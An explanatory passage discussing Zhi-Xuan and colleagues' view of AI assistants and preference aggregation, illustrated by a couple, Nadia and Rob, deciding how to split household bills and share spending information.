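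By that standard, the AI can reasonably guess at the greens. For the bills, it should show the couple what each split would cost them and let them choose. It also shouldn't try to settle the matter by adding up their preferences. The usual formula for doing that is a weighted sum:

value for the household = w₁ × value for Nadia + w₂ × value for Rob

If the weights are equal and value just means money, Nadia's gain cancels Rob's loss. Different weights would give a definite answer, but somebody would have to justify them, and the couple would be arguing about fairness again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer rules that the people affected can agree on, with vetoes in some cases. For example, Nadia and Rob could each have a veto over who sees their own spending.

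One objection is that an AI that helps people form preferences has more influence over them than one that follows instructions, because it picks which options and reasons to show. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to say which changes in people's values are legitimate. They want society to decide the standards for assistants collectively, though for now AI companies are deciding them.

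When an assistant follows stated preferences, the user can at least predict the result. If Rob types "split everything equally and stop asking", he has made his view clear, and a lecture on fairness would be irritating. The assistant would only need to make the change and add one line saying that Nadia hasn't agreed to it yet.
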